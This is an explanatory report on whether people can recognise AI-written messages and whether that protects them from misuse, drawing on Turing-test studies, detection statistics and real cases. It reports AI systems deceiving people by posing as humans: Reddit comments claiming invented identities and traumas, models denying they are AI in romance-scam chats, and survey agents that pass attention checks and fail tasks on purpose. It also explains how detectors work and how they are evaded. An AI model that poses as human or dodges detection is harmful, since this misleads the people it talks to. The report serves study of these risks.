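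As with voices, how well people spot fake images depends heavily on which software made them. In one of the experiments in Ramos's review, 104 adults recognised 64% of AI-generated images of landscapes and buildings overall, but only 29% of those made by the generator FLUX.1-dev. The overall figure includes images from generators that are easier to spot, which a deceiver has no reason to use.

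## Why test scores do not give detection rates in ordinary use

In nearly all of these experiments, people knew that they were looking for AI. Someone who opens an email from a supplier or answers a message on a dating site usually isn't. This matters for the argument that leads from the Turing test to misuse, which has four premises:

1. Judges in the test cannot tell a machine from a human.
2. People who fail at this in the test will also fail in ordinary use.
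3. People's ability to notice AI is what now guards them against its misuse.
4. Noticing the AI would prevent the harm.

If all four claims are true, people have lost their protection. The experiments with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 support the claim about judges, at least for short chats with well-instructed models. Applying the test results to ordinary use requires separate evidence, because the conditions differ from those of the test in several ways, and these differences don't all have the same effect.

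### How the test differs from an inbox

| In the test | In ordinary use | Effect on spotting AI |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is looking for a machine | Most people assume that a person wrote to them | Harder |
| Exactly one of two witnesses is a machine | Nobody knows how common AI is, and there is often no human for comparison | Harder |
| The judge may ask anything | Odd questions seem rude, and a voicemail cannot answer | Slightly harder |
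| A wrong accusation costs nothing | It may insult a friend or lose a customer | Fewer accusations, both right and wrong |
| Researchers chose a convincing persona | Many chatbots have no disguise | Easier |
| The judge knows nothing else about the witness | People may know the sender or be able to check | Easier |

Being unable to ask questions probably matters least, since Rathi and colleagues' readers lost little by working only from transcripts. But those transcripts included the judges' attempts to expose a machine. *Inverse Turing Bench* gives this as a reason conversations from Turing tests may contain more useful clues than conversations in which nobody suspects a machine.

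Jakesch and colleagues tested whether modest stakes improve detection by offering half of their readers of dating profiles a bonus for getting at least 75% right. The bonus made no difference, presumably because extra effort doesn't help someone who relies on the wrong cues. A bonus also doesn't recreate the risk of offending a real person, which gives people a reason to keep quiet about their suspicions.

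Knowing the supposed sender of a message can make an imitation much easier to detect. Wellyanto and colleagues describe the Individual Turing Test, in which systems imitated a volunteer using about ten years of the volunteer's private messages. The imitations were far more convincing to strangers than to the volunteer's acquaintances. A judge in an ordinary Turing test doesn't have this advantage, because both witnesses are strangers.

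### Ability and willingness to say "AI"

A reader can miss an AI message because it looks just like a human one, or because it looks odd but not odd enough to justify an accusation. Signal detection theory, the source of the conversion between single texts and pairs, separates these two causes. The reader says "AI" when a message seems machine-like enough to pass some threshold. Researchers call the distance between the average impressions that human and AI messages make the reader's sensitivity, *d′*, and calculate it as

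*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it.

A reader with a *d′* of 1 has a modest but real ability to recognise AI. The results depend on where that reader sets the threshold:

| When the reader says "AI" | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| At the slightest suspicion | 95% | 74% |
| When AI seems more likely than not, with equal numbers of each | 69% | 31% |
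| Only when fairly sure | 26% | 5% |

Someone who is right 69% of the time in an experiment could therefore be just as good at telling AI messages from human ones in ordinary life and still catch only about a quarter of the AI messages, because they don't want to accuse people wrongly.

Scores from three-party tests, in which the judge compares a pair, also need to be converted to accuracy on single items. If the judge picks correctly in a share *P* of pairs, the judge's sensitivity is *d′* = √2 · z(*P*), and an unbiased judge with that sensitivity would classify single items correctly with probability Φ(*d′*/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and z is its inverse.

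*Inverse Turing Bench* provides a check on this conversion. GPTZero, a commercial detector, identified the human in 89.4% of pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games. That gives a *d′* of about 1.77 and predicts about 81% accuracy on single conversations. When GPTZero labeled the same conversations one at a time, without a second one for comparison, its accuracy was 77.4%, 12 percentage points lower than on pairs. The gap between predicted and actual accuracy could come from its threshold, which may not suit short chats, or from scores that don't follow bell curves.

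Converting from these pairs to single conversations lowers the human judges' accuracy less, from about 55% to 53%. With GPT-4.5 in its persona, they picked the human only 27% of the time, which makes *d′* negative, at about −0.87. If that carried over to single messages, changing the threshold wouldn't help, because both trusting and suspicious readers would accuse a larger share of the humans than of the machines.

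However, the conversion corrects only for the format. It assumes that the reader of a single message is as alert as a judge in a test. Experiments with people who had no warning are needed to show what happens when readers are less alert.

### What people notice without a warning

The most direct comparison in conversation comes from a 2026 experiment by Kober and colleagues with only 21 women, which Ramos includes in his review. Participants were right 85% of the time when they knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot, and 52% of the time when they didn't. With so few people, both figures are rough, but the gap is large and in the expected direction.

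*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment without a warned group. The 786 participants worked by text in teams of three on a survival problem, an ethical dilemma or a creative writing task. The researchers didn't disclose that some teams had one or two AI members. Participants labelled each teammate as human, AI or "not sure" only after the task.

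Participants correctly labelled 217 of the 685 AI teammates as AI (32%), but also gave that label to 245 of the 887 humans (28%). Their sensitivity (*d′*) was only 0.12, not significantly different from zero. They did rate the AI teammates slightly but significantly lower for humanness, at 5.1 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.4 for the humans. They probably noticed some difference, but too little to help them much in identifying the AI teammates.

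Reluctance to say "AI" also lowered the hit rate. Participants used the label in 29% of their judgements, although 44% of their teammates were AI. With the same *d′* and an unbiased threshold, they would have identified about 52% of the AI teammates and mislabelled 48% of the humans. Yan and colleagues call the lean towards "human" slight, but their measure, β, stays close to 1 whenever sensitivity is close to zero, however rarely people say "AI". Jakesch and colleagues found a much weaker lean among readers who knew that some profiles came from an AI and who called 54% of the profiles human when half were. Researchers who study lying call the habit of believing others by default the truth default.

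Each participant in Yan and colleagues' experiment judged only two teammates, which is too few to tell skill from luck, so the data can't support their further conclusion that no minority of participants was skilled at detection. The experiment also can't show how much a warning would have helped. Jones and Bergen's judges were warned, but their *d′* was only about 0.16 across all the machines in *Inverse Turing Bench*, so the lack of a warning may not be the main reason the teams did poorly.

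Asking whether a teammate was an AI also makes people consider the possibility, so even a 32% hit rate may overstate what they would have noticed unprompted. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, avoided this problem by asking a vaguer question. They showed one group in the UK five short clips of the actor Tom Cruise, including one well-made deepfake, and showed another group only genuine clips. Afterwards, 32.9% of the first group and 34.1% of the second said they had noticed something out of the ordinary. Given the size of the groups, the deepfake could have raised the share who noticed something by at most about six percentage points.

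A third group saw the same clips as the first after a warning that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake and nothing else, and nearly half chose more than one clip. A fully correct answer required judging all five clips correctly. Someone who judges each clip correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, would do that only about 22% of the time. Among people who chose just one clip, roughly two in five chose the deepfake, compared with the one in five expected from guessing. The warned viewers therefore seem to have had some ability to spot the fake. But the groups answered different questions, so we can't tell from these results how much of that ability came from the warning.

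Readers of emails also seem to take a human writer for granted. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, had 647 people imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a friend or an application to be a nanny. ChatGPT had written every email. The researchers told some participants that Alex had written the email alone, some that an AI had generated all of it, and some that it could be either. The rest heard nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence, which the researchers combined into a standardised score:

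| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote the email | 0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| An AI wrote the email | −0.94 |

People who heard nothing about AI judged Alex as they would have judged someone known to have written the email. Those who knew that either a person or an AI could have written it were more critical. If their impression was a weighted average of the impressions people form when they know a human wrote the email and when they know an AI did, they put the probability of AI at 19.4%.

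Zhu and Molnar consider this estimate too low because 46% of participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. But that figure counts everyone who did so even once, so it doesn't show what share of messages come from AI. Participants had used AI this way on an average of 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16%, so the 19.4% estimate may be reasonable. More importantly, participants didn't allow for the possibility of AI use until somebody mentioned it. The emails were imaginary, and people might be more careful with a real applicant for a childcare job. Still, the result fits the Personal Imitation Game, in which most of the judges who faced the machine never suspected an AI.

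### When few messages come from AI

Even someone who is looking for AI and has some skill at spotting it faces a further problem. Laboratory experiments usually contain about as many AI items as human ones, but in many settings AI items may be much rarer. Lewis and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show why this matters. If a share *b* of messages comes from AI, the probability that a flagged message really does is

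hit rate × *b* ÷ [hit rate × *b* + false alarm rate × (1 − *b*)].

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 messages in an inbox are AI-made. This 5% base rate is only an illustration, since the true rate varies and is unknown in most settings. A reader with a hit rate of 55% and a false alarm rate of 45%, slightly better than guessing, would flag about 28 of the AI messages and 427 of the human ones. Of these 455 flagged messages, 6% are AI-made. Any message in the inbox already had a 5% chance of being AI-made, so the reader's suspicion adds almost no information.

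A much better reader, with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, would flag 45 AI messages and about 48 human ones. Just under half (49%) of these 93 flagged messages would be from AI. In a laboratory where half of the messages came from AI, 95% of the messages the same reader flagged would be from AI. The proportion is lower in the inbox because far more of its messages are from humans, so the reader has more chances to flag one by mistake.

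Overall accuracy does not reflect this. The better reader judges 94.8% of the messages in the inbox correctly and misses only five of the 50 AI messages. Somebody who never suspects anything judges 95% correctly but misses all 50. A single accuracy figure for ordinary use would therefore reveal very little about protection, even if somebody could measure it.

Whether it is enough for about half of accusations to be right depends on what a flag leads to. If it only leads to a phone call before a payment, 48 unnecessary calls may be acceptable for catching 45 AI messages, but if it leads to a charge of cheating, about half of the people charged are innocent. At a low base rate, most accusations will be correct only if the reader has a very low false alarm rate. Few people are as accurate as the best of Russell and colleagues' five readers, who recognised 93% of AI articles and wrongly flagged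 about 1% of human ones. At those rates, about 83% of accusations in the same inbox would be right.

### Who bears the false accusations

These mistakes harm honest writers. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) reports three experiments on such mistakes, with 940 participants in total. Participants read press releases by fictional freelancers, each with a name and a photograph, and said whether they thought the freelancer had used AI. People wrote all the press releases, but the researchers edited half to sound more like AI by adding wordy sentences and replacing common words with rarer ones.

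Readers attributed between 35% and 42% of these human-written texts to AI across the groups compared. They suspected men more often than women (42% compared with 35%), but only when the text had the AI-like edits. They also suspected freelancers with East Asian names and faces more often than white American ones (also 42% compared with 35%), but that difference was no longer significant after controlling for writing style. The researchers found no significant difference between Black and white freelancers.

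Writing style influenced readers' suspicion more consistently than identity did. Readers were clearly more suspicious of the edited texts in the experiments on race and nationality, and the result of the gender experiment was in the same direction. People who naturally write in the formal, wordy style that readers associate with AI are therefore at risk of being mistaken for it. The overall false alarm rates are probably higher than they would be among unsuspecting customers, because the readers knew they were looking for AI and half of the texts imitated it.

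On a scale from 0 to 100, readers' stated likelihood of hiring a freelancer fell from around 75 when they were sure a human had written the text to about 40 when they were sure it was AI. Suspicion may not have caused all of this drop, because readers who thought a text was badly written might have been more inclined both to blame AI and to reject the writer. Zhu and Molnar avoid this problem because their participants judged the same emails and differed only in what the researchers told them. Participants thought less of Alex when told that Alex might have used AI. They had no way of knowing whether this was true, so a sender who had written the same email without AI would have been judged just as harshly.

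Warnings can therefore do harm even when they help people catch more AI. Lewis and colleagues present a model in which a warning may raise both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, leaving people's beliefs no more accurate overall. They cite an earlier experiment in which a general warning about deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve videos, whether fake or real. Someone who appears in an embarrassing but genuine video can also exploit such doubts by calling it a deepfake, an effect known as the liar's dividend.

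### Models that fail the test can still deceive

If an alert judge in a Turing test can't recognise a machine, an unsuspecting person who has only the conversation to go on probably can't either. But a machine that fails the test could still do harm, since the judges may have caught it only because they were looking for one.

In 1989, as a student at University College Dublin, Humphrys connected a program much like ELIZA to BITNET, a network that linked universities (*How My Program Passed the Turing Test*). The program answered messages when he was logged out, had no memory of what anyone had said, and was extremely rude. Friends who knew it was a program played with it briefly. On 2 May, a stranger at Drake University in Iowa who didn't know it was a program argued with it for an hour and a half.

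The stranger complained that he seemed to be talking to a robot that repeated everything, and asked whether two people were using the account. But he attributed the repetition to a person sending stock phrases from some sort of control. A judge in a Turing test would have needed far less evidence to decide that the other party was a machine. In signal detection terms, the stranger could see a difference, but his threshold for concluding that no human was there was extremely high.

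Humphrys attributes much of the deception to surprise, and also thinks the program's insults and questions about sex made the stranger too angry to think clearly. Several other people who came across the program without warning gave up almost at once, so this case is evidence that such deception can happen, not that it is common. Even rare deception may be enough for someone who can send the same message to thousands of people and needs only a few replies.

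In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA. Yet GPT-4o wrote the emails in Zhu and Molnar's experiment, and readers who were told nothing about AI treated them as Alex's own work. Writing one polished email is easier than convincing a judge who asks questions, so the model could succeed at the first task and fail at the second.

However, people sometimes recognize an AI that isn't labelled. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 509 participants discussed a policy with a chatbot that carried no AI label. When asked afterwards, 98% said they had talked with an AI chatbot, and almost 30% remembered seeing an AI label, though there was none. The chatbot wasn't pretending to be a particular person, and people may now expect a chatbot in an online study's chat window, which nobody on BITNET did in 1989. A model that is obvious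 in a company's help window could therefore go unnoticed in an email that seems to come from a colleague.

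## Where undisclosed AI has passed as human in practice

Mistaking a model for a colleague leads to harm only if nothing else prevents the harm. The third premise of the argument from the Turing test to misuse is that people's ability to notice AI is what now protects them. If that is right, harm should usually follow when nobody notices the AI, and when a deception is discovered, it should usually be because somebody recognised the AI.

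The known cases are a biased sample, because deceptions that nobody exposed leave no record, and neither do messages that the first reader recognised as AI and deleted. These cases show what the harm depended on and who discovered the deception, but not how often undisclosed AI succeeds.

### Four months on a debating forum

Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used accounts there to post comments written by language models, including the Llama 3.1 model that passed Jones and Bergen's test. They did not tell the members, the moderators or Reddit.

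*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, reports how often comments earned a delta:

| Who wrote the comment | Earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI that had the poster's likely age, politics and other traits | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI that had only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2% to 3% |

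These figures may overstate how persuasive the AI was. The researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which cut the number from 1,061 to 478, and people who delete their posts may be harder to persuade. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%, which is still more than twice the human rate.

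No group saw the same arguments with an AI label, so the experiment can't show how much of this persuasion depended on passing for human. The accounts' false testimony certainly depended on it, because a story of first-hand experience is worthless as evidence if nobody had the experience. An argument about teachers' pay, by contrast, can be good whoever wrote it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an ethnic group, while 65% appealed to first-hand experience. One account posed as a man who had survived statutory rape, and another as a trauma counsellor.

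According to the draft, members "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments. Their silence is weak evidence that nobody suspected it. *META* (2025), the AI Incident Database's copy of the moderators' later announcement, includes a note that members could discuss the fake accounts there without breaking the forum's Rule 3, so calling somebody a bot at other times presumably risked breaking it. Members with doubts could also have stopped replying without saying why.

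The researchers themselves disclosed the AI to the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told the members in April. Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service, apparently about 20, since Jaidka and Ahmed count 33 accounts and the moderators listed 13 as still active. But Reddit's chief legal officer said the company had not known about the experiment, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit's checks seem to have caught many of the accounts without anyone at the company realising they were part of an AI experiment.

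People disagree about how much harm the experiment did. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the university's view that the risks were minimal, although the university formally warned the lead researcher. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, pointed to members' reactions as evidence of harm. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots. Nobody measured the distress or the loss of trust, but both would have come largely from learning about the deception. If members had spotted the AI earlier, they would have argued with fewer fake people but would still have had reason to trust the forum less.

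Daniel Dennett warned of this kind of damage in *The Atlantic* in 2023. He called AI systems that pose as humans "counterfeit people" and compared them to counterfeit money, which governments punish severely because it undermines confidence in real money. Forged banknotes do some harm even to people who never receive one, because shopkeepers start to doubt genuine notes. Similarly, a member of the forum with a true story of abuse may now face doubts about it.

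### AI respondents in online surveys

Researchers and pollsters who pay people to fill in online surveys rely mostly on trick questions and software to check that the respondents are human. Hardly anyone reads the answers to judge whether a human wrote them.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that the usual trick questions now do little to detect AI. Westwood's AI respondent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which test whether a respondent has read the question and followed its instructions. It also declined 98% of tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. Turing had likewise expected a machine to get sums wrong on purpose to avoid being identified.

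Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses could have changed which candidate led in national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The seven polls he used averaged about 1,600 respondents. A one-point lead in a poll of that size is 16 people, so 17 fake responses for the other candidate would reverse it. The number is small mostly because the race was close, and 17 dishonest humans would have the same effect. An attacker would also have to get the fake respondents into the sample. Westwood thinks that is easiest in surveys anyone can join, and that polls which select people by address or random telephone number are probably immune.

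Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that an AI which completes one survey may still be caught by a platform that tracks each account's history, device and behaviour over many surveys. Westwood did not test this harder task, and he withheld his code, so others cannot check his results. The critics' distinction between completing one survey and going undetected over many is a good one, although one of the five works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply.

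To find out how many AI respondents there really are, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested people on seven platforms. They first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, so that they knew how often each test mistook a human for an AI. The five best tests together flagged only 2.4% of these people, but they flagged every commercial AI agent that had just a short set of instructions. An agent here is a program that can fill in a whole survey by itself. The same five tests flagged very different shares of respondents across the platforms:

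| Source of respondents | Flagged as possible AI |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

A flagged respondent may still be human, because people at home sometimes look up answers or paste in text. A flag is also more likely to be wrong on a platform where fewer respondents are AI. If the tests catch every AI and wrongly flag 2.4% of humans, nearly four in ten flagged respondents on Prolific are human, compared with fewer than one in 25 on Mechanical Turk.

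The most effective single test used how respondents typed their answers, not what they wrote. It flagged all of the agents given short instructions and none of the people who took the survey in person. Someone who read only the finished answers could not have seen this evidence, however good they were at recognising AI prose.

One expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that passed four of the five every time. The expert did not try to evade the fifth. Each survey cost the agent $6.23 and paid $1, so it lost money even when it passed for human. The cost would deter somebody who wanted to change a poll less, since even 52 responses would cost only a few hundred dollars.

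Zhang and colleagues also found that suspected AI responses can change a survey's results. Mechanical Turk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than people tested in person did (2.33 compared with 0.86). Without the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer significant. However, a person who secretly used AI to answer would probably also call it acceptable, so this question can't separate AI agents from people who cheat.

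A study funded by Prolific found far fewer AI respondents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's software flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The lead author, Andrew Gordon, thinks the flagged answers probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots, because they were poor and real chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. Westwood replied that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders test its software. The study also used only participants with high approval ratings, which may have lowered the numbers.

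Both studies suggest that the problem is much worse on Mechanical Turk than elsewhere, but neither shows that AI agents are the main source of bad data. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman says that many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment. Other participants are who they claim to be but get a model to write for them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Checking that a human was at the keyboard would not have screened out either group.

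### Romance fraud with human and AI operators

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster wins someone's affection by text over weeks or months and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, many of them victims of trafficking, and five people the scams had targeted. The insiders said the gangs already used language models widely. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust, while managers took over when it was time to ask for money.

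The researchers also tested whether a language model could build trust. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with a human operator and a language model, believing both were human. They trusted the model significantly more than the human operator (p = 0.007), and 46% did what the model asked, compared with 18% for the operator.

With so few participants, that gap in compliance amounts to only about six people. The participants had also signed up to talk to strangers, and the researchers had told them that both partners were people, so they had less reason for suspicion than someone who gets an unexpected message. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can gain trust when people take it for a human, but it can't show how many targets of a real scam would make that mistake, or how many would then send money.

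Noticing AI is not enough to protect people from investment scams. Gressel and colleagues report that criminals have laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years, in an industry that still relies on human workers. A perfect Turing test judge would have correctly identified those workers as human and could still have lost their savings, because the workers lied about who they were and whether the investment existed.

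AI could make the fraud much cheaper by replacing most of the workers who write the messages. It could also make the gangs harder to find, since they would no longer need large compounds that police can raid.

Asking the other party whether they are an AI doesn't help much, because Gressel and colleagues found that models from all the major vendors they tested would deny it. Three popular content filters also flagged none of the scam conversations, because friendly messages look harmless until someone asks for money. The clearest warning may come when victims, who have usually paid by then, try to withdraw their money and face invented fees or a frozen account.

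### Fake journalists and unwitting researchers

Influence campaigns also test what passing as human achieves, because their operators want people to notice them as well as believe them. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had acted against one Russian and one Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT.

The Russian operators ran a fake organisation called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published was these employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of the campaign's false claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

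The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also posted AI-written comments on social media, but Antoniuk reports that these drew little attention.

The campaigns that got stories into established news outlets seem to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators claimed in reports to their superiors that they had provoked a response from a member of the European Parliament, but they had reason to exaggerate.

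It isn't clear whether readers thought humans wrote the Iranian comments, but passing as human would not have helped much if hardly anybody read them. The articles depended more on editors accepting work from journalists who did not exist than on the text passing as human. A human ghostwriter could have deceived those editors just as well, and an editor might have discovered the fraud by phoning the supposed journalist's previous employer, without any skill at recognising AI text.

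OpenAI discovered the campaigns by investigating accounts on its own service. The operators had also used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, so OpenAI could read their own descriptions of the campaigns. A company can detect campaigns this way only if the operators use its service. Someone who runs a downloaded model such as Llama 3.1 on their own computer leaves no such records with its developer, so OpenAI's reports probably overstate how often investigators can find these operations.

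### What readers suspect when nobody asks them

There is little record of what ordinary readers thought in these cases, but book reviews give some idea of when people suspect AI unprompted. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Reviewers said they suspected AI had written the book in only 38 of them (4.4%). The share was 35% for books about generative AI and 3% for the rest. The sample was mostly reviews that other shoppers had found helpful, so the figures don't show what share of all readers were suspicious.

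Nobody knows which of these books an AI wrote, so we can't calculate what share of the accusations were right. Some were certainly wrong, because two reviewers accused books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. A book's subject also seems to affect suspicion. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4% if it was about gardening, history or self-help. Some reviewers took bad grammar as a sign of AI, while Russell and colleagues' expert readers looked for flawless grammar.

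The strongest accusations relied on evidence other than the writing style. Reviewers of gardening books complained of an author who didn't seem to exist, photographs of the wrong plants, and a figure in a colouring book with leaves growing out of its head. People can check clues like these without knowing how a language model writes.

Reviewers' suspicions that a book was AI-written had no visible effect on its sales. Accused books ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than the others, and the most accused book still averaged 4.1 stars. The comparison covers only books that were already selling well, so it can't rule out that suspicion ruined the sales of others. Most of these reviewers had presumably read the book before they complained, and their warnings could help only shoppers who read the reviews.

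Some people who are unsure whether something is AI-generated ask others for help. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) collected 7,945 posts from r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members submit images, videos and recordings and judge them together. Anyone who calls an item AI-generated has to explain why. A forum like this may combine different people's clues, as Russell and colleagues' majority vote did, but it can't help someone who never becomes suspicious.

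### Whether the harm depended on passing as human

Some of these harms required AI to pass as human. Survey companies don't knowingly pay AI respondents, and nobody would accept a labelled chatbot's story of surviving rape as testimony. But gangs built romance fraud into a huge industry with human workers, and the fake research centre employed real people, so neither of those harms required it.

Passing as human was also generally not enough for misuse to succeed. The undetected survey agent lost money on every survey, and a romance fraudster with a convincing model still needs the victim to pay and the payment to go through. The Reddit experiment comes closest to an exception, because the main wrong was the deception itself. Even there, the comments could change members' minds only if members found the arguments persuasive.

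How these cases came to light also counts against the idea that people mainly protect themselves by noticing AI. The Zurich researchers disclosed their own experiment, OpenAI found the influence campaigns in its account records, and typing patterns revealed the survey agents. Readers did identify some suspicious books, but mostly after buying them. If people's ability to recognise AI protected them so little in these cases, losing it removes less protection than the argument assumes.

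That is not very reassuring, because the other safeguards were slow. The Reddit accounts argued with people for four months, and nearly 100 articles had appeared under the invented journalists' names by the time OpenAI announced its findings.

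## What detection software and watermarks add to human judgement

Researchers caught survey agents by how they typed, and OpenAI found influence campaigns in its account records. Someone who receives an email has neither kind of evidence, only the text. Software can also analyse the text, and often finds differences that people miss. A model that passes the Turing test with human judges may therefore still be detectable.

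### The same games with software as the judge

*Inverse Turing Bench* tested software on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The software read both transcripts and had to pick the one with the human witness. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right 89.4% of the time. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were right 77.9% and 75.9% of the time. The people who had judged the same games live were right only 54.6% of the time.

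The persona prompt made a large difference to both the language models and the people:

| Judge | Machine had no persona | Machine had a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Human judges | 68.5% | 39.9% |

An accuracy of 58% or 59% over 271 persona games is still better than guessing, and much better than that of the people, who usually chose the machine. GPTZero did about equally well with and without a persona. It did worst against ELIZA, picking the human in 59% of 61 pairs, which could be luck, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 picked the human every time. Without the ELIZA games, GPTZero's accuracy would have been about 93%.

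People can fail to recognise a machine because nothing in its text gives it away, or because they miss the signs. *Beyond pass or fail* separates these two explanations. In its experiments, 3,824 people each read a short story and two correct answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from GPT-4 or GPT-5. A simple formula based on 12 features, such as length, punctuation and typos, distinguished human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. GPT-5's answers were therefore slightly more like human ones, but still easy to tell apart with this formula.

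When people were asked to find the human answer, their sensitivity (*d′*, where zero means guessing) fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5. They still gave weight to length, which had helped them identify GPT-4's answers but didn't help with GPT-5's. GPT-5 did the same task with a *d′* of 2.01, not far from the method's maximum of about 2.6. But nobody had asked GPT-5 to write like a person, so its answers were probably easier to recognise than those of a model with a persona.

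### How detectors work

A likelihood-based detector uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. It combines these probabilities into a single figure, often the perplexity, which is one divided by their geometric mean. A low perplexity means the model could easily have produced the same words, so the detector flags texts with a perplexity below a threshold.

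If the four tokens of a short reply have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, its perplexity is about 2.7. Replacing the last token with a slang word whose probability is 0.002 raises the perplexity to 8.4. In a text of 100 tokens, the same change would raise it by only about 5%. One unusual word can therefore change how a perplexity-based detector classifies a short message, but it has little effect on the result for an article.

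A detector called DetectGPT uses a variation on this idea. It makes small changes to a text that keep its meaning, and measures how much less probable the text becomes. Text from a language model tends to lose more probability than human text, because the model tends to generate words to which it assigns high probability. On the game transcripts, DetectGPT was right only 46% of the time. This could be because *Inverse Turing Bench* ran it with a small, old language model, or because chat replies of a few words leave little to change.

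A trained classifier learns from examples to tell human text from machine text. Its developers collect texts of known origin, turn each into numbers, and adjust the weight of each number until the resulting score separates the two groups as well as possible. The numbers can be a dozen simple measurements, as in *Beyond pass or fail*, or thousands of values inside a neural network. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, a classifier that only counted the witness's words was right 47% of the time. DistilBERT, a small neural network that takes word order and context into account, reached 78% after training on whole conversations from the same games.

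*Inverse Turing Bench* groups GPTZero with the likelihood-based detectors, but also explains that GPTZero's developers trained it to find statistical patterns in the output of popular language models. This training probably explains why it succeeds with personas and fails with ELIZA. A persona changes a model's tone and life story, but the model's word choice still seems to contain patterns that nobody would notice by reading.

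Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's stock phrases, and most of its other words come from what the judge has just typed. Its words are therefore human in a sense, and only the way they fit the conversation is wrong. A judge who follows the meaning notices this at once, but a detector trained on language models has not learned to spot it. *Inverse Turing Bench* suggests combining the two kinds of evidence, which might catch both ELIZA and a persona, but did not test this.

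### When chatbots are the judges

Language models have been much worse judges in other experiments. In October, Agarwal (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* that seven chatbots had identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. Agarwal was almost certainly describing *When machines judge humanness*, in which seven models asked hidden participants up to ten questions each and also identified three AIs. That study included 238 tests, some with human participants, so the 98 are presumably the ones with an AI.

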